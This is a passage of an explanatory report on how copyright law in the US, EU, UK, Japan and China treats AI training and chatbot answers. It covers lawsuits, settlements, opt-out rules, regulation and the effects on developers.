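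Neither ruling binds other judges. When the Third Circuit decided the Ross case, no US appeals court had yet ruled on training generative AI.

### Why the pirated books cost $1.5 billion

Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites. In early 2024 it hired a former leader of Google's book-scanning project, then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one.

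Judge Alsup treated the pirated copies separately because Anthropic had used them to build a permanent general library, where it kept books even after deciding not to train on them. He therefore did not accept that the later training excused the downloading. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites, but Judge Chhabria considered those downloads in light of their eventual purpose, which was training. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to other people through file-sharing software.

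Alsup's decision left Anthropic facing a trial over the library, in which it risked very large damages. A US copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages without proving any loss. The court sets these at between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total rises with the number of works, and neither the price of a book nor the defendant's income limits it.

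Even the maximum would barely cover a single novelist's cost of suing a large company. But in July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The settlement covered more than 482,000 books, and the table shows that number multiplied by the amounts in the statute.

| Amount per book | Basis | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Statutory minimum | $362 million |
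| About $3,100 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion |

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, about a month after the class ruling. It paid roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Alsup gave preliminary approval that September and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's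 landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

Under the settlement, Anthropic paid for past copying but got no licence to train on the books in future. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. Alsup's finding that training was fair use had already made it much less likely that a court would order either.

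If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, the 482,000 books would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million, about 1/150 of what it paid over the pirated copies. Under Alsup's ruling, copyright adds very little to the cost of training on printed books if the developer buys them. But owners who sell material only by subscription can still ban training in the contract.

### News, music and film

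Newspapers may have stronger evidence of harm than the novelists did. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its backer Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the chatbot to get them. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main infringement claims to proceed without deciding whether the training was fair use. The lawsuit burdened OpenAI well before any verdict, as a magistrate judge ordered it in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations so that the plaintiffs could search them for copied articles.

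Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 and asked the court to stop it from training on their lyrics while the case went on. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer harm that money could not repair. In January 2026 publishers sued Anthropic again, this time over the alleged piracy of more than 20,000 songs. They sought more than $3 billion, based on the maximum of $150,000 per song for wilful infringement. Judge Alsup had treated pirated copies separately from training, which gave owners a claim that could succeed even if training itself was fair use.

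In June 2024, the large record companies sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose services turn a written description into a finished song. These songs compete directly with the copied works. Three companies control most of the recordings, so they can organise a lawsuit much more easily than scattered novelists can.

Film studios followed a year later, when Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September. Statutory damages are a weaker threat than in the earlier suits because fewer works are involved. A studio that proved wilful infringement of 150 films could win at most $22.5 million in statutory damages, and an injunction would be a much greater danger to Midjourney.

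### What the defendants did after being sued

If lawsuits slow AI, we would expect the defendants to have released models later, raised less money or changed what they built. The table compares what each company did after the first of the suits discussed here.

| Company | Sued | Afterwards | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | 2020 | Closed its platform in 2021 | Left the market |
| Meta | July 2023 | Released Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 | No visible delay |
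| OpenAI | December 2023 | Released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025; announced a $40 billion funding round in 2025 | No visible delay |
| Anthropic | October 2023 | Released Claude 3 in 2024 and Claude 4 in 2025; raised $13 billion in September 2025 | Paid $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy its pirated files |
| Suno | June 2024 | Raised $250 million in November 2025 | Agreed to replace its models with licensed ones |
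| Udio | June 2024 | Settled with Universal Music in October 2025 | Stopped users from downloading their songs |
| Midjourney | June 2025 | Released its first video model a week later | No visible delay |

None of the large developers visibly stopped training or held back a model because of these suits. Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic announced its $13 billion funding round a week after agreeing to settle for less than an eighth of that amount.

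The companies changed how they got their data. Anthropic began buying and scanning printed books in early 2024, after authors had sued Meta but months before Bartz sued Anthropic, which suggests that the risk of a lawsuit over books was already affecting its decisions. According to Chhabria's ruling, Meta's staff discussed spending as much as $100 million on book licences, then gave up on licensing and used a pirate library. In messages disclosed in the case, an employee warned that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use defence. The unsettled law thus discouraged Meta from paying for books but did not slow its training.

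Meta also became less open about its training data. Its paper on the first LLaMA model, in February 2023, named a collection of pirated books among the sources. The paper on Llama 2, published eleven days after Kadrey sued, described the data only as publicly available online material. Meta must have written most of that paper before the suit, so the suit alone can't explain the change. Meta may also have wanted to keep the list from competitors. But a developer that publishes its sources now gives potential plaintiffs a list of works they could sue over.

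Lawsuits changed products most clearly in music. Udio disabled downloads as soon as it settled with Universal and said it would launch a licensed service in 2026. Suno agreed with Warner Music to retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready, and to limit downloads to paying customers. Neither company closed, and people could still generate songs, though with less freedom to use them elsewhere. The suits therefore restricted this kind of AI more than they delayed it.

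Suno and Udio also show that a small company can survive a copyright suit. The record companies were willing to sell them licences, but Thomson Reuters told the appeals court that it had refused to license its material to Ross. An owner that runs a competing service may gain more if a rival closes than if it pays for a licence. A large developer can fight such an owner for years or train on something else, but a start-up built around one kind of data may be unable to do either.

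Statutory damages add to this disadvantage because they don't depend on a defendant's size. A start-up that had raised $100 million and downloaded the same books as Anthropic would have owed $362 million even at the legal minimum. It could have avoided the bill by buying the books, so the rule mainly punishes small companies that cut corners. Legal costs are harder to avoid, since even a careful company may have to pay lawyers for years before it wins a lawsuit. Some founders may have given up or failed to find investors for that reason, and court records would not show it.

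## What do the EU and the UK allow?

The EU and the UK have specific laws on text and data mining, so developers can find out much of what is lawful before they start copying. American developers find out only after a court has weighed the four fair use factors. In the EU, a company may copy works for training unless their owners object, while in the UK it needs permission unless the copying is for non-commercial research. The stricter British rule has little effect on the chatbots that British people use, because the companies behind them train their models abroad.

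### Article 4 and the right to object

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets universities, libraries and similar bodies mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 matters more to AI companies, because it lets anyone mine for any purpose, including profit, as long as they have lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out. A developer may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires.

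Once an owner opts out, the developer needs a licence, as the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, confirmed in a reply to the European Parliament. Article 4 therefore requires the owner to object, rather than the developer to ask. Where the law requires permission first, the developer must trace every owner, which is practically impossible for orphan works, whose owners can't be identified or found. Under Article 4 these works stay available because no owner opts out.

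The condition of lawful access rules out some sources. In his opinion in the dolphin case, Advocate General Szpunar wrote that developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get round technical protection, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German technology site. A developer that downloaded pirated books, as Anthropic did, could not rely on Article 4 for them. It would probably pay less than in the US, though, because EU law has no equivalent of American statutory damages. When setting damages, European courts usually start from the owner's loss or the licence fee the infringer should have paid.

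### What counts as an opt-out

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the parts that automated programs, called crawlers, should stay out of. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it or has to.

Courts have had to decide whether ordinary words can also count as a machine-readable objection. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, downloaded a photographer's picture in 2021 while compiling a huge public collection of images and captions. The agency that displayed the picture banned automated copying in its terms of use. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that plain language might be enough, since AI can read it. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION, and held that the agency's terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.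 Szpunar similarly writes that terms of use can suffice if current crawlers understand them reliably. A sentence on a website could therefore be a valid opt-out now even if it would not have been in 2021, and more sentences will qualify as AI improves.

This makes it harder for a developer to know what it must do, because its crawler may have to interpret legal text on millions of sites in dozens of languages. Begoña González Otero writes in *AI and copyright*, published for the law firm Garrigues, that the European debate has moved from whether the exception covers training to how opt-outs should work in practice.

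With robots.txt, a site traditionally had to name each company's crawler separately, so an owner could not single out a crawler they had never heard of. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to read one shared signal, which an Anthropic employee had drafted for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. A site can use the signal to refuse training on everything except, for example, its press releases. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the scheme as voluntary and promises to implement it in the coming months.

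Site owners have to add the new signal themselves. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reports that an existing rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count, even if it tells them to stay away. The companies also differ on what the signal covers. Google will apply it to the pages Gemini retrieves to answer questions as well as to training, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

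No version of robots.txt covers copies of a work on other websites, even though copyright covers those copies too. If a photographer blocks crawlers on her own site but has sold a picture to 40 magazines, a crawler can copy it from any magazine that has not opted out. Opt-outs therefore work much better for a newspaper that publishes on its own site than for a freelance illustrator.

The Commission has been trying to settle which opt-out signals developers must obey. It consulted on this from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The law firm CMS reports that the Commission then set out to broker agreement on a standard list. Until developers have that list, each must either guess which objections a court would recognise or skip every site that shows any sign of objecting, and so lose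 data it could lawfully have used.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 4 on its own gives copyright owners little help against a developer that trains in the US. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is meant to close this gap. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs. A recital, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, says this duty applies wherever the training took place, which would make it a condition of entering the EU market. Recitals aren't legally binding on their own, so lawyers dispute how far the duty reaches.

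Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, they list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. A newspaper may learn from the summary that a developer copied its site, but a novelist cannot find out whether a particular book was in the data. In a survey from a British artists' collecting society, cited by the UK government, 22% of respondents had identified their work in AI training, and 63% were unsure whether it had been used. Szpunar points to the summary as a way for owners to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. It is a weak check, because a list of domains does not show whether the crawler visited a site before or after the owner objected.

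A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the duties. According to the European Commission, companies that sign it promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of this requires developers to pay anyone. The Act adds paperwork and requires a crawler that can read opt-outs, but these cost little for a company that spends billions on computing. Losing the data that opt-outs remove hurts developers more, and how much they lose depends on how many owners opt out.

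### Song lyrics inside a model

In November 2025 a German court found a limit to Article 4 that applies even when rights holders have not opted out. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT reproduced them largely intact when asked.

The Munich Regional Court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them. It accepted that the mining exception could cover the copies a developer makes while assembling and analysing its data. But in its view, a lasting copy inside the model goes beyond analysis and harms the songwriters' ability to sell their work. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers, not the users who typed the questions. It ordered the company to stop and to pay damages, and refused its request for six months to adapt. The ruling was open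 to appeal, and other German courts do not have to follow it.

The order concerned nine songs, and a developer can use a filter to stop a chatbot from reciting them. The reasoning behind the order is a greater threat to developers. If the weights themselves are an unlawful copy, filtering the answers does not end the infringement, and a copyright owner could ask a court to bar the model until the developer retrains it, which is another case of the hold-up problem. Developers can reduce the risk before training by removing duplicates from their data, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in the data. Popular lyrics are a hard case, since hundreds of websites carry them.

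### The opinion in the dolphin case

Like Company v Google, the case about the singer and his dolphins, is the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. The publisher claims that Google infringed its rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It relies only on the press publishers' right, not on copyright in the articles. A Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers.

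On 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions on training. He called them hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He gave his views anyway, for completeness, but warned that some were only provisional.

In those views, Article 4 generally allows training on protected works. The harder issue was the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal sale of works nor unreasonably harm their owners. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce owners' income from it. But he also thought negotiating with each owner separately would be very costly, and he concluded that the test did not call for a narrower reading of Article 4. He sided with the developers even though he counted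 lost licence fees, which Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, had refused to do.

He treated retrieval differently, because he thinks the publishers' right does apply to it. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the right protects the investment that goes into a publication and gives nobody a monopoly on the news. He would therefore find an infringing copy if access was unlawful, such as by getting round a paywall, or if an answer reused the article's expression so recognisably that it replaced the original.

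A chatbot also infringes the separate right to make an article available to the public if its answers systematically reproduce the publisher's expression in this way. The company that runs the chatbot is liable if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to all have implicitly agreed to this use. According to Rijo, he also thought paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful.

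Google may still win. Szpunar did not think Gemini's summary of the dolphin story, which included an invented pool, met his test. He also thought Google seemed to have suitable safeguards.

Complying with his test looks easy. KIberblick suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing each answer with its source. A company that already runs a chatbot could probably add these measures in weeks. But a developer needs the publisher's consent to use paywalled articles at all.

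The judges are free to decide otherwise, but they follow such advice most of the time, according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). Their ruling is expected within about six months of the opinion, according to the same article. If they also adopt Szpunar's view that the training questions are hypothetical, their first ruling on generative AI will not settle whether training is lawful, and national courts would keep deciding that themselves, as the Munich court did.

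The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the judges to be careful. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues criticise the Hungarian court for confusing chatbots, language models and search engines with one another. They fear that a rash decision would push Europe into a licensing economy, in which it buys AI as a service from foreign multinationals and creators still don't get a fair share. Szpunar's advice to focus on the answers avoids much of that risk.

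### Can publishers say no?

Szpunar considers the outcome balanced because it leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position. Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so a publisher that can withhold its articles can sell them.

Thibault Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counted 34 passages in which Szpunar makes an assumption about the market, and 18 of them cite no source. The assumption about bargaining is also hard to reconcile with Szpunar's statement, eight points earlier, that Google uses the same bots to index pages for its search engine and to collect them for its chatbot. A publisher that blocks those bots may disappear from the search results.

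Suppose a news site earns €1 million a year from advertising, and 60% of its readers arrive through Google. Disappearing from search would cost it up to €600,000 a year. If its articles are worth €50,000 a year to Gemini, the site would lose far more by refusing Google than it could gain by selling to it. Google can usually find the same news on another site, so it can wait, as Schrepel notes, while the news site cannot.

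Google disagrees, and points to the controls it offers. A robots.txt setting called Google-Extended lets a site refuse Gemini without affecting its place in search results. Schrepel's objection is therefore weaker for the Gemini chatbot than for the AI summaries at the top of Google's search page, which the setting does not control. Kitson (2026) reports in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that Angela Mills Wade, director of the European Publishers Council, said publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and their rights. The Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's conduct eleven months before the opinion.

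Copyright slows AI less because publishers lack bargaining power. If blocking Google would lose them too much search traffic, Google can keep retrieving their articles without paying, even if the law entitles them to refuse. Smaller AI companies have no search engine, so publishers can block them without losing that traffic. The same rule may therefore slow Google's competitors more than Google.

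### Britain's narrower exception

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the 2019 directive and then chose not to adopt it, so it has neither the directive's Article 4 nor its press publishers' right. The UK's 2014 exception allows text and data mining for non-commercial research if the researcher has lawful access to the material, and publishers cannot use subscription terms to forbid it. A university team can use the exception, but if its members start a company, they cannot take their collection of copied articles with them.

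Commercial developers need a licence for any copying they do in Britain, but British rules on copying for training do not cover training done abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its photographs. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial in 2025 because the computers were abroad and it had no evidence that any of the training had taken place in the UK.

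Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, which Parliament wrote with physical goods such as pirated books in mind. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the rule can apply to something intangible, such as a file on a remote server. She still ruled against Getty, because Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and so the model was not a copy of them. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because some early versions of the model had produced pictures bearing Getty's watermark.

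Her ruling came one week before the Munich court found copies of song lyrics inside OpenAI's model. The two results can be reconciled, because GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion kept its photographs. A British claimant with evidence of memorisation might do better. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import rule. A win on that point would matter far more than the original claim, because it could make it unlawful to offer a foreign-trained model in Britain. After her ruling, a developer could avoid British copyright law on training by renting computers abroad.

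### Four options and no decision

British governments have tried to change the law twice. In 2022 officials proposed allowing text and data mining for any purpose, but the government dropped the plan in 2023 after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 a new government consulted on four options and favoured a copyright exception that lets rights holders opt out, similar to the EU's Article 4. The UK government's assessment describes the effects officials now expect from each option.

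| Option | Commercial training in Britain | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Needs a licence | Licensing grows, but copyright still holds back the training of general-purpose models |
| Strengthen copyright | Needs a licence, with disclosure and a market-access rule | More income for owners, with a risk that leading models arrive late or not at all |
| Broad exception | Free | Helps AI companies most, but may reduce investment in creative work |
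| Exception with opt-out | Free unless the owner objects | Better for AI companies than today's law, with an uncertain effect on creators |

Officials admit that an opt-out would have little legal effect if developers kept copying the same works in other countries. An owner's objection binds only people who copy in countries where it has legal force. The EU has tried to deal with this through the AI Act, but the British proposal to favour an opt-out had no equivalent.

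More than 11,500 people and organisations answered the consultation. Of those who used the government's online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% chose the option the government preferred. Respondents chose to take part, and creators had campaigned hard, so the figures are a better measure of how strongly creators felt than of public opinion. The results still made the government's plan politically difficult.

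In March 2026 the government published a report and the assessment, but it named no preferred option and put no monetary value on any of the options. It said it would not reform the law until it was confident that the change would work for both sides. The creative industries contribute £146 billion a year to the economy, against about £12 billion from the AI sector, although the first figure includes software companies and much of the AI sector. The government also cites estimates that the use of AI could add £55–140 billion to annual output by 2030. Each side can therefore claim to have more money at stake. Any bill would need another full assessment, so commercial developers in Britain will probably work under the 2014 exception for some time.

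### Where each set of rules bites

For a company that wants to train a model and sell it in both Paris and London, the table shows where copyright would stop it or cost it money, taking Szpunar's opinion as the best guide to EU law until the judges rule.

| Activity | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial training on local computers | Free, except for works whose owners have opted out and unlawful sources | Needs a licence |
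| Selling a model trained abroad | Allowed, with a copyright policy and a data summary | Allowed under the Getty ruling |
| Answering from a freely available news article | Allowed unless the answer follows the article's expression too closely | Ordinary copyright applies, and no court has tested it on a chatbot |

The company would therefore have little reason to train in London and some reason not to. If it trained in Virginia instead, British law would hardly affect its launch. The EU's rules would still apply when it launched in Paris. It would have to give up some data and do some engineering work on how its chatbot answers, but neither requires a long delay.

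The British rule burdens firms most when they cannot easily go abroad. For example, a small company in Leeds that adapts a ready-made model to help surveyors may need to copy thousands of copyrighted reports and manuals. In Germany it could copy any that it had lawful access to, unless the owner had opted out, but in Britain it has to get every owner's permission first, or rent computers overseas and hire a lawyer to check that this is legal. British copyright law is therefore more likely to slow the specialist products that small firms build on top of the leading models than the models themselves.

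## What do Japan and China allow?

In Japan, the small Leeds firm that adapts a model for surveyors could copy the reports it trains on without permission, and the owners could not opt out. China's written rules are closer to Britain's, but Chinese courts have so far done little to stop developers training on copyrighted work. China now has several of the world's strongest AI developers and Japan has none, so a permissive copyright law is evidently not enough to produce them.

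### Copying without enjoyment

Japan passed the world's first TDM exception in 2009 and replaced it in 2018 with a wider rule, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act. According to Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, the article lets anyone use a work in any way necessary, as long as the aim is not for them or anyone else to "enjoy" the ideas or feelings it expresses. The Act gives data analysis as an example. Someone who reads a novel enjoys it in this sense, even if she dislikes the book, while a program that measures how often one word follows another does not. Legislators reasoned that such copying has little effect on the market for the work, so requiring permission each time would hold back innovation for no good reason.

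Japan's exception is much broader than Article 4 of the EU directive. It covers commercial training, lets a company annotate works or pass a finished dataset to someone else, and does not require lawful access. Ota and Sasaki (2025) conclude in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*, a newsletter from a Tokyo law firm, that it can cover works taken from behind a paywall or from an obvious pirate site. Downloading pirated books to train on them may therefore be lawful in Japan, but keeping them afterwards in a general library, as Anthropic did, probably would not be.

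In Japan, a developer that knowingly uses a pirate site still takes a risk. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Japanese chapter is by the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, warns that a court is then more likely to hold the developer responsible if the model later produces infringing copies. A website's terms can also bind a developer that has agreed to them, even if copyright law allows the use.

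### Where the exception stops

In 2023 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, asked a group of experts to explain how the Copyright Act applies to AI, so that companies and artists would not have to wait for court rulings. The group received 24,938 public comments on its draft and published its "General Understanding" in March 2024. The document guides courts and companies but does not bind judges.

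According to the guidance, a developer loses the exception if it also intends the model to reproduce what is in the training data. For example, someone might further train a finished image model on pictures of one manga character so that it can draw that character. If a model reproduces its training data "remarkably" often, a court may take this as a sign of that intent. The committee added "remarkably" after Ueno, one of its members, objected that without it companies might feel obliged to prevent even ordinary overlaps. Training is therefore not unlawful just because the resulting chatbot occasionally recites a song lyric. Japanese lawyers also don't usually regard a model's weights as a copy of the works it learned from, which makes a ruling like the one in Munich less likely.

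Article 30-4 also excludes copying that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The clearest example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. If a publisher sells its archive this way and blocks crawlers from its website, a developer that gets round the block and assembles the same archive has taken the product without paying for it. A robots.txt file has no general legal force in Japan, but ignoring one can count against the developer in such a case. A publisher can thus gain some of the protection of a European opt-out by selling its data for analysis, but an illustrator with no such database to sell gains very little.

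The committee debated models trained on the work of a single creator, such as the film studio Ghibli. Some commentators think the exception should not cover this training because it could destroy the creator's future sales. The guidance follows the conventional view that copyright protects particular drawings and not a style.

### The newspapers and Perplexity

The Tokyo District Court is now considering the limits of Article 30-4. Perplexity, an American start-up, searches the web and writes answers from what it finds, so many users never visit the source pages. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued it on 7 August 2025. Two other newspapers, Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun, sued jointly on 26 August, saying that Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files and used articles that Nikkei reserves for subscribers. They also say that some of its answers attributed false information to them.

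Yomiuri is asking for ¥16,500 (about $112) for each of 119,467 articles, which comes to ¥1.97 billion. Adding 10%, the usual allowance for lawyers' fees in such claims, gives the ¥2.17 billion it is seeking. Nikkei and Asahi are each seeking ¥2.2 billion. If courts generally adopted Yomiuri's price, a service that used a million Japanese news articles a year would owe about $112 million a year.

All three newspapers also want injunctions. Perplexity disputes the claims, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Both suits were still pending when Chambers updated its guide in September 2026.

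Perplexity's copying during retrieval may count as data analysis under Article 30-4. Its answers would need to rely on Article 47-5, which lets a search or analysis service show a "minor" part of a work alongside its results. A two-line extract probably qualifies, but half an article does not. The judges will also have to decide whether taking paywalled news unreasonably harms the publisher.

The newspapers could lose their copyright claims against Perplexity and still win damages. In 2005 a Japanese court held that copyright did not protect Yomiuri's headlines, but it awarded damages against a company that had systematically copied them, because Yomiuri had spent labour and money on them. The court refused an injunction, so a similar result against Perplexity would make retrieval more expensive without blocking it.

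Perplexity, which American newspapers have sued in New York, argues that users cause any infringing answers by the questions they ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). Japanese law also holds the user responsible by default, but a court can treat the company as the infringer if its system often produces infringing material, or if the company knew this was likely and did nothing.

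In August 2026 the Cabinet Office published a voluntary code that goes beyond what the Act requires. It asks AI developers and providers to respect paywalls and robots.txt, to publish information about their training data, and to tell an owner who is preparing to sue whether its web pages are in that data. A company that accepts the code must follow each principle or explain why it does not. Chambers expects Japanese companies to take the code seriously even though nobody can enforce it. If foreign companies take it less seriously, it will burden Japanese developers more than their rivals.

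### Why Japan has no frontier developer

By the end of 2026, Japanese developers had had this freedom for almost eight years, but none had trained a model that rivalled the best American or Chinese ones. Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025, about 30 Chinese ones and five from South Korea. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* does not list Japan. Neither China nor South Korea had a specific exception for text and data mining when its developers built those models.

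Money explains more of the gap between countries in AI than copyright does. Japan plans to spend about ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) on AI development over the five years from fiscal 2026, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news site. That is about two-thirds of what Anthropic is estimated to have spent on computing in a single quarter of 2026. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). China competes with less private investment, at $12.4 billion, but that figure excludes state funding and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

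Japanese companies have mostly bought foreign models or built smaller ones. DIGITIMES put the largest Japanese models at around 700 billion parameters in April 2026. The government now uses its own purchasing to create demand, and its Digital Agency is testing models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and the Tokyo developer Preferred Networks. Noetra, a new company with 44 investors, is developing a model meant partly for robots, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Training data for robots comes largely from cameras and sensors in factories, and copyright hardly restricts such data anywhere.

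Article 30-4 gave Japanese firms certainty that they could copy, but American companies copied anyway and defended themselves later. Japan's exception would have been a bigger advantage if other countries had stopped their developers from copying, and the advantage would grow if American appeals courts ruled against the makers of chatbots. Douzenis, in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, argues that clear and flexible rules help AI research, but concedes that favourable copyright law can't make up for every weakness in other areas. Japan might have even fewer developers without the exception.

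### What China's rules say

China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and commercial AI training is not among them. The closest exception lets teachers and researchers make a small number of copies for teaching or scientific research, whereas building an AI product can involve copying millions of works.

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. Since 15 August 2023, the measures have required anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. A draft released that April would have barred training data that contained infringing material. The final text forbids only infringement, so if a court held that copyright law permits training, the measures would permit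 it too.

The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a model first and deal with the regulator before launch, when services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment. Technical requirements issued in February 2024 tell providers to check their data for intellectual property problems before training and to exclude any data where they find them.

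A strict reading of these rules would have stopped most large Chinese models, since developers everywhere train on unlicensed text from the open web. But the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Its assessments focus on chatbots' answers to users, especially about politics, and it has left copyright mainly to the courts.

### Ultraman in court

The best-known Chinese rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero whose Chinese licensee sued two AI services. One was a website that let paying users generate pictures, including pictures of Ultraman, with another company's model. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the website to stop producing pictures of Ultraman, for instance by blocking keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The licensee had asked for 300,000. The court also expected such services to warn users about infringement,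 label AI images and provide a way to complain. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the website had not trained the model. The judges said a young industry should not carry too heavy a burden.

The other service let users upload pictures, train small add-ons to an image model and share them. Some users made Ultraman add-ons. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had helped them infringe, because the character was famous and the platform should have noticed. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the ruling that December.

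The Hangzhou judges said that courts should be fairly lenient about the data that goes into a model and stricter about its output. They said training could count as fair use if it did not aim to reproduce the original expression and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. This resembles the Japanese test, although no Chinese statute contains it. Neither judgment gave developers much reason to slow down, because blocking a character's name takes days and the damages were smaller than most legal fees.

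### Who owns an AI picture

Chinese courts have also been more willing than American ones to protect what people make with AI. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Li, the plaintiff, owned the copyright in a picture of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had written more than 150 prompts and adjusted the settings, which the court considered his own intellectual work. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

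Copyright protection is not automatic. Liu's *From Adversarial Litigation to Licensing Markets AI Copyright Governance in Transition* compares later cases. In one, the court asked whether the user had made individual choices and contributed substantially to the image. In another, a Shanghai court held that prompts are unprotected ideas.

These rulings affect adoption more than training. A Chinese advertising agency has more reason to use an AI image tool if it can own the pictures and stop rivals from copying them. But Yang and Zhang's model suggests that stronger protection also draws creators away from the handmade work that AI models need.

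### Lenient towards its own developers, for now

Few Chinese cases have directly tested whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work. Four illustrators sued the social media company Xiaohongshu in 2023 over an image generator that they believed was trained on their pictures. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024 and had published no judgment a year later. In January 2025 the video platform iQiyi sued MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, over both the training and the output of its video generator, but asked for only about 100,000 yuan. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California, where damages can be far larger.

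Chinese government policy favours AI developers. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for copyright and data rules suited to AI development, without saying what they should be. Chinese companies can therefore train on copyrighted work for now, but officials or judges could stop tolerating it. A developer in Hangzhou now probably faces more copyright risk in the countries where it sells its models than at home.

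### Singapore and India

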